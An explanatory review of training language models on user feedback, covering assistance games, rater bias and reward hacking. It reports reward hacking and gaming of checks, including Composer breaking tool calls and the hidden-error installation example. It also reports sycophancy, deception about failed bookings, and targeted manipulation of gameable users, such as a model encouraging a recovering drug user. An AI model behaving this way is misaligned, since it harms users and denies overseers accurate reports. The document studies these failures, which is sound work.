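In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers YES but goes on to say that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.06 once the model is given the complaint. The comma's signal is then ln(0.06 / 0.6), or about −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is about +0.05. Training would then discourage the extra words and leave the correct answer alone, whereas a single thumbs-down would count against the whole reply.

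The team trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations without anyone having to label anything. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, improved modestly. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the share of prompts whose instructions it followed rose from 83.9% to 85.0%.

The method relies on the model to interpret the reply and on the user to be right. If a user "corrects" a true statement and the model accepts the correction, training lowers the probability of the tokens in the true statement. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the signal does not distinguish well-meant replies from deliberately false feedback.

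### Inferring the goal from what someone does

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal the reward depends on. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act, rather than waiting for the person to judge its behaviour.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the idea to building houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke off one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm had learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero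 trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses those predictions to plan ahead. A simulated builder working alone placed or removed blocks 200 times and completed 71% of a house. With the assistant, the builder did so only 158 times, and the pair completed 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

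Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the assistant's incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's real goal and not on their approval. This is true of the game as defined, but in practice the assistant has to infer the goal from a model of how people behave, and a mistake in that model can do the same damage as a mistake in a reward model.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which such a mistake leaves a person with no way to get what they want. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the next one. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone. Under that assumption, someone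 who wants the wide shape would always place the next block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape but the robot initially thinks it only 20% likely. After the person places a block at the side, the robot's estimate rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

The robot still guesses the tall shape and puts the last block on top. The person can't prevent this by starting on top, because that would ruin the wide shape at once. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial estimate is below one third.

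The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would signal this by placing a block on top, so the robot now takes a block at the side as a sign that they want the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in games where each goal has its own distinguishing move and making that move carries no penalty. Many games lack this property. The robot's certainty also depends on people signalling in this way, and someone who wants the tall shape but absent-mindedly starts at the side will now get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the approach on the grounds that a robot which responds more strongly to people's actions gives them more control. The evidence so far consists of calculations for the block example, without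 human participants.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person's needs vary and the person and the assistant must learn to work together. The number of joint strategies grows very quickly. With ten needs and five actions on each side, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

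The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and typical results may be much better. But it holds only if the person also follows a learning algorithm and the assistant sees the true reward after every round, which a chatbot or a health app cannot do. The guarantee also assumes that earlier rounds do not change the person's needs. If they do, as when someone tires of prompts, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn.

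### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of the labels flip at random because annotators misread or click the wrong button. A's share of the labels falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The gap between their Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but A still scores higher. A gets a majority about 89% of the time with 25 labels and 99% of the time with 100. Random flips reverse the ranking only if they affect more than half of the labels.

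Now suppose that A is accurate and B contains a pleasing error, such as an inflated estimate of how well the user's business will do, and that 60% of raters choose B because of the error. B wins about 85% of the time with 25 labels, 97% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. A small sample sometimes ranks A first by chance, but this becomes less likely as labels are added. A policy that maximises the learned score will then choose B every time, even though 40% of raters preferred A.

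A bias that affects every answer equally does not change the ranking. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, write an estimated reward as the true reward plus an offset shared by all candidates plus an error specific to each one. A judge who gives every answer half a point too much changes only the shared offset, so only the specific errors can affect the ranking. If none of these errors exceeds ε in size, choosing the candidate with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε of true reward compared with choosing the best one, because the chosen candidate may be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε.

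When some people give no feedback, the resulting error can differ from one answer to another. Imagine that 1,000 people see answer A and 800 are satisfied, while another 1,000 see answer B and 600 are satisfied. For both answers, 1% of satisfied people give a thumbs-up. A's faults are obvious and annoying, so 10% of its dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down. B's faults only make people stop using the system, so just 1% of its dissatisfied users do. A then gets 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 29%, while B gets 6 and 4, a rate of 60%. The worse answer has about twice the approval rate, and collecting more reactions in the same way will not correct the error.

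Delay has a similar effect. Someone approves an answer when they read it, buys a product when it looks right and accepts code when it runs, but the bad advice, poor fit or hidden bug may not appear until weeks later. If these harms are more common with one option than another, the early reactions favour the wrong one. Kongsilp suggests learning from later behaviour such as returns and cancellations, which would catch some of these errors but require a longer wait.

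People may also disagree with each other. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, a reward model trained on their pooled choices scores short answers higher, and a policy that maximises the score gives everyone short answers. The pooled data would look the same if every user were undecided and chose short answers 60% of the time, but the policy would then do far less harm. Counting choices also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of users gain one point from getting A instead of B and the other 40% lose three, A wins the vote but leaves people worse off by 0.6 points on average, assuming a point is worth the same to everyone. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values, so their analysis does not cover disagreement.

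Even with one rater, choices alone don't show whether a preference for B is a mistake or a real wish. The rater may want encouragement more than accuracy, or may have missed the error. Lang and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that we can't infer both what someone values and how they go wrong without further assumptions.

### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater who sees only a summary or a log has to guess what else happened. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the reward expected under that belief. Ordinary training then learns how good events look to the rater, G_obs, instead of how good they are, G. The gap between the two is either an overestimation error, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), or an underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

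The paper uses these errors to define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but achieves less in reality, so it gives up real value to make its work visible. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

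The theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose the best-looking policy looks better than the truly best policy but has a lower true value. Then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof relies on the fact that any policy's average appearance equals its true value plus its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻. The average of E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, which requires a higher average E⁺ (deceptive inflation) or a lower average E⁻ (overjustification).

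The paper's main example is an assistant that has installed a graphics driver and must now install CUDA, a package that depends on it. The assistant can run the installation normally, in which case the log shows any error, or it can suppress error messages. A failed installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses one more because the rater dislikes concealment. Not trying loses no points. If the log shows nothing after the driver installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely.

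| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation failed, error visible | An error | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Installation not attempted | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks two points better than the visible one. Successful installations look the same whether or not error messages are suppressed, so a policy trained on these judgements learns to suppress them. In general, hiding a failure earns more reward than showing it if the rater's suspicion of a hidden failure is below 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. With r = 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure to discourage hiding.

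More suspicion creates a different problem, called overjustification. At 90% suspicion, an empty log looks worth −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. If the installation is almost certain to fail, the assistant should not attempt it, but training now favours trying and failing visibly.

Training can work better when it accounts for the rater's limited view. In four small simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while a version given what the rater saw and believed found it in three. But outside a simulation, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. The rater's choices also leave out some information. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show which of the two the rater would prefer.

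Kongsilp found the same weakness when the agent concealed nothing. In a customer-service test, a simulated customer talked to an agent that changed bookings and orders in a database the customer couldn't see. Customers often thanked the agent sincerely after it had failed. The classifier read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it passed on for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two agents went from completing 23% of its test tasks to completing 4%. Agents trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%, so part of the decline has another cause. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where agents that learned from customers' thanks ended at 2% and those that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%.

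### Tests with wrong, missing and ambiguous feedback

Tan and colleagues tested how much bad feedback a learning system can tolerate. Their agents did office and AI research tasks, and a simulated user gave feedback once per task. After each task, the agent made seven more attempts in copies of the original workspace. A frozen copy of the starting model turned the task, the first attempt and the feedback into a list of criteria, then used the list to score the new attempts. The team removed half the feedback in one test and all the written comments in another, leaving only scores. In three further tests, the feedback was misleading with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%.

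Performance on new research tasks fell gradually as the feedback got worse. Even when 80% of the feedback was wrong, the agent did better than before training and better than a version whose criteria came from the task description alone. This is surprising, because wrong labels at that rate would turn a 70% preference for A into a 62% preference for B. It probably happened because the criteria also drew on the task and the agent's first attempt, which the wrong feedback didn't affect. The result therefore supports combining feedback with other evidence more than trusting bad feedback. Each test also ran for only 20 training steps.

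Kongsilp's shopping agents were far more fragile. Of 20 agents that learned through one of the three classifiers, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Among the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and that one had never learned anything. Kongsilp's agents imitated the attempts the classifier accepted, and they had at most six such attempts on the first night, so one mistake could make up most of what an agent trained on. Tan and colleagues' agents learned from comparisons among seven attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

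Four of the third classifier's five agents got worse over time, even though at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but only between 9 and 22 after 60 days. The classifier accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was available, so a shortage of examples may have caused the decline. However, agents with even fewer examples had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment, and nobody has run the longer test needed to settle the question.

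Many follow-up messages are not feedback at all. When Kleine Buening and colleagues paired a request for an email with an unrelated follow-up about multiplication, the signal was close to zero for every token. Occasionally a change of subject produced a weak positive signal, in effect counting as mild approval. The 14,000 conversations in their main experiment came from a collection that others had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of the original. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's helpfulness score rose to 50.7%, compared with 51.9% using the filtered conversations, and its score on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%.

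Other replies do ask for a change but don't make clear whether the user wants it once or always. A user who writes "Make it shorter" may always prefer short answers or may just be reading on a phone. To separate the two, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, record how a language model's internal activity changes between its first answer and its answer after the user's feedback. They average these changes over many of that user's sessions and add the result to the model's activity when it answers a new question. In the average, changes specific to one task should largely cancel out, leaving those that recur.

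In a test with 40 simulated users, the best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons, from 1,364 to 1,605. On the usual scale, that gap means winning about 80% of comparisons with the unadjusted model. A language model played the user and judged the answers, so the result shows agreement with simulated preferences. Averaging also can't distinguish preferences that serve the person from those that don't. If someone asks for a more encouraging answer in every session, averaging preserves that preference too.

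## How policies win approval without serving people better

A flawed reward model will misjudge some answers, but it does more harm when a policy trains on it than when a developer only uses it for measurement. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the policy tends to learn the answers that the reward model overrates. The result is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward without serving the goal behind it.

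This can happen without the system intending it. In best-of-N sampling, a common method, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and training makes the policy more likely to produce answers like it. If 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a phrase the reward model always favours, and the policy writes four answers per prompt, about 3.9% of the selected answers will contain the phrase (1 − 0.99⁴). If the policy then used the phrase that often, a second round would raise the figure to about 15% and a third to about 47%. Real training moves more slowly, partly because developers penalise a policy for drifting far from its starting point.

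A model can learn to repeat a phrase that appeared in high-scoring answers even if the phrase wasn't what people liked about them. OpenAI ran into a mostly harmless case when its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal meant to flag good answers from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to other styles. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than the previous model did.

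### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a score based on Love reactions, the hearts that users can leave on messages from Meta's AI chatbot, Meta AI. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up because people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

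The reward model was trained to predict the chance that a message would get a heart, using a million past messages, 100,000 of which had received one. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real reactions. However, the team had not trained any of those versions to raise the score, so the correlation gives little evidence of how well the score would predict reactions to a chatbot that had been.

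Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on the Love score. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
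| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The goodbyes came from a pattern in the old data. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The pleasant conversation led to both the heart and the farewell, but a policy can add the farewell without it. When one user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, a high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

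Yet the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. The highest weight added about 20,800 messages with "bye" per million. If such messages still received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. Some users may have enjoyed the conversation more, but hearts don't measure whether they also got better help, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

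Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. But only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter, and here they show a modest loss. The gap of 0.25 between the untouched version and the higher-weight one means that expert annotators would prefer the untouched version's answer about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

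Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, where the policy did not repeat its goodbyes. But the share of messages with "bye" nearly tripled there too, so the hack had probably begun before readers would notice it. The training setup also allowed it, because each reward model had its own set of prompts, and a pointless goodbye on the Love prompts apparently brought no helpfulness penalty. Lowering the weight limited the problem. As a future fix, the team suggests a constraint that counts hearts only for answers that are already helpful.

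### Ways to avoid a bad mark

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains almost continuously on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for programmers. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens from its use, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. Because the cycle takes about five hours, the training data is *on-policy* or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the version being trained. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

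In live comparisons, the process raised the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Composer also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward measures, so a hack that raised the reward could have improved them too.

Two hacks appeared. One involved *tool calls*, which Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example in which the call was invalid. If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, a valid attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on average, while a broken call earns neither reward nor penalty. Training therefore makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Jackson and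 colleagues write that Composer broke its calls deliberately, but this process would produce the same behaviour without any plan. They fixed the flaw by keeping broken calls as negative examples, each scored −1, so that a broken call is never better than a valid attempt.

In the other hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions where it would otherwise have made risky edits, and its editing rate fell. Part of the reward came from its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. This flaw is harder to repair because a question is sometimes the right reply. If every question counted as a failure, Composer would learn to guess what ambiguous requests meant. Jackson and colleagues say only that they changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. A small penalty for each question is one way to do this. With a penalty of 0.2 and the rewards above, asking has a higher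 expected reward than editing only if the edit has less than a 40% chance of success.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a policy that exploits the reward just scores higher. Real users want their work done, so they object, and each hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but reward hacking is only possible when the reward fails to capture what users want.

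Cursor's examples only partly support the argument that users expose reward hacks. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding that evidence. The team discovered the missing edits by monitoring Composer's behaviour, while the reward was reinforcing the problem. Users can expose a hack only if they notice it and mind it, and their objection reaches someone who can act on it.

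### Errors that people miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how often people fail to notice. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with about 2.4 simple tests on average, so the team set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. After the model was trained on this reward, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and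 after training, the share of wrong programs the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests. Some wrong programs now passed all of those tests, and the code had become harder to read, which made the students rely more on testing.

In the other task, the model answered a question about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. A different group of 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

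The passage results are now doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found flaws in the code that made reward hacking much more likely. The policy saw only 482 tokens of each passage, although the average passage had about 5,000, and the reward model saw none of the passage. In most cases, the policy could only guess and then argue persuasively for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose with the reward. They tested this with one of the two reward models and did not repeat the human judgements.

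Wen's team replied that the restriction was realistic, because hurried people can't check a long text either. That is true of some raters, but it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the text. The programming result is better supported. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The remaining evidence supports the narrower claim that a reward based only on what people check can produce errors that people miss.

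### The agreeable update

Users can also notice a behaviour and like it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

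The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Before the release, results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

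By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled it after live tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. By this account,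 the tests measured how often people returned as well as their opinions, and both measures favoured the wrong decision.

The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, may have combined to produce it. These included the thumbs signal, changes to memory and the use of fresher data. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested that signal's effect directly. Its account shows what the model did and which checks failed to stop the release, but not how much the thumbs signal contributed.

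A small change in weights could plausibly have had this effect. For example, a flattering answer might lose 1 point on the main reward and gain 2 points from users. With 30% of the weight on user feedback, flattery changes the total by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1, or −0.1, so training discourages it. With 40%, the same user ratings lead to a change of +0.2, so training encourages it.

OpenAI announced that behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release even when live comparisons look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The first two changes address the failure most directly, because they don't depend on users disliking the model's responses.

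### Why flattery earns good ratings

Rewarding flattery matters more if flattery leaves people worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how common it is and how it affects people. They first gave 11 language models requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided they were, the models still endorsed their actions 51% of the time. The researchers report that, overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is apparently a difference in percentage points, since one of the human baselines is zero.

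Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Everyone gave their answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
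|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 points | −0.49 points |

The people who became surer of themselves also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Making the tone warmer or more neutral didn't significantly change how people judged the conflict. Telling them that the advice came from an AI didn't either, although they trusted such advice less. A company therefore can't expect a label or a plainer style to undo the effect.

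These results explain why a thumbs signal can favour sycophancy. They are also evidence against rewarding return visits instead. Meta chose hearts because they were linked to continued use, but flattery also made people want to return more.

The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and included no neutral reply, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the real conflicts, nobody could check who was in the wrong, and some participants may have been right to feel confirmed. The main outcomes were intentions, measured straight after a single conversation, among people in the United States. Still, when participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

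### When users find out

Feedback from ordinary use shows the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

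In about 50 cases, users had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and many regretted it at once. One common complaint was "it wasn't me". According to *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the study, people tended to give poor ratings to conversations they appeared to have acted on. In another group of about 50 cases, people had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, in some cases ending relationships or losing money. Most kept believing the theories, so they had no complaint. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed some.

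Cursor's argument therefore works well for a program that crashes in front of its user, but less well for bugs that surface later, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work. That should expose more bugs, but it would not help with advice that misleads people but leaves them satisfied.

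Some people recognise a chatbot's flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Users had compared its answers with those of other chatbots, asked the same question from opposite sides or submitted business ideas they knew to be bad. One who tested a start-up's plans this way found that ChatGPT supported every suggestion. Such checks take effort and some prior suspicion. The researchers found the discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't tell from this sample how many users become suspicious.

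The same discussions included people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who wanted affirmation and said it helped them. A rule that treated all welcome agreement as reward hacking would take this away from them. A thumbs-up looks the same whether the agreement comforted someone or confirmed a mistake, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what happened to the person afterwards. A policy may also learn to behave badly only with users who are gameable, meaning that it can lead them to approve of harmful behaviour. If there are few such users, an average rating can hide the harm.

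## How policies learn to treat susceptible users differently

Personalisation lets a health app leave a tired user alone, but it also lets a policy harm only some users. If a policy can tell users apart, it earns the most reward by giving each of them whatever wins that person's approval. Suppose people ask a chatbot about a bad habit, and 98% of them would rate sound advice at 8 out of 10 and encouragement to continue at 2. The other 2% are gameable and would rate the advice at 4 and the encouragement at 9.

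| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users, sound advice for the rest | 8.02 |

The selective policy has the highest average, but only by 0.1 points. Developers who watched only the average would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm.

A policy can't observe directly which users are gameable, so it relies on cues such as how they write. With these ratings, encouragement earns more reward on average once the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are gameable, a cue needs to be only 1.2 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. If 2% are gameable, it must be about 59 times as common. Vague cues therefore protect a small group, but the policy can still learn to target it if a cue is distinctive enough.

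### Thumbs from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would find such a policy. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with eight billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users in four settings:

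- In *therapy talk*, users describe a problem such as gambling or smoking and want permission to carry on.
- In *booking assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. Users can't see the error and dislike hearing about it.
- In *action advice*, users wonder whether to try something risky for the first time. Those who try it have a good experience and may then rate the chatbot more highly.
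- In *political questions*, users want the chatbot to agree with them.

The simulated users rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The team treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to give more answers like the first group and fewer like the second. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

At first, every user was gameable. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, telling people that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely. Three models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

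Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with others in therapy talk. The chatbot received notes that described each gameable user as gullible or too dependent on it, and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still advising everyone else properly.

A version of the model trained with 10% gameable users gave opposite advice in response to the same message, depending on its notes about the user. In the message, a restaurant owner who had given up methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether to take a small hit to stay awake at work. The model told him that he needed it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urged him to stay clean when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

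The team had asked this version to write out its reasoning before answering. In the harmful case it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". Such explicit statements were rare, and most of the reasoning presented harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the quoted statement is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. However, the overall pattern suggests that someone checking the reasoning for bad intentions would often find apparent concern for the user.

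The team's method of choosing training examples may have made a small group of users easier to target. If the team selected the best-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations across all users, and conversations with gameable users got the top ratings, 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the selected examples.

The notes also identified gameable users almost perfectly, so the team tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one test, the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had learned to exploit those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Removing explicit vulnerability labels from a user's profile would therefore not prevent targeting if other details reveal the same information.

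In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. About a fifth of the harmful conversations involved people who did not want that response. With fewer gameable users, uncertain guesses would earn reward less often, so the model should make fewer of these mistakes.

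### Safety data and filters

The team tried to prevent the harm by adding general safety examples to every round of training. This made little difference in therapy talk, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. A likely reason is that the safety examples contain no user whose notes say "gullible", so a model can answer ordinary safety questions well and still encourage such a user.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. The team tried three versions, which gave this model a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

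In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who gave up never found out that the booking had failed. The team had told the filter that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this hardly helped.

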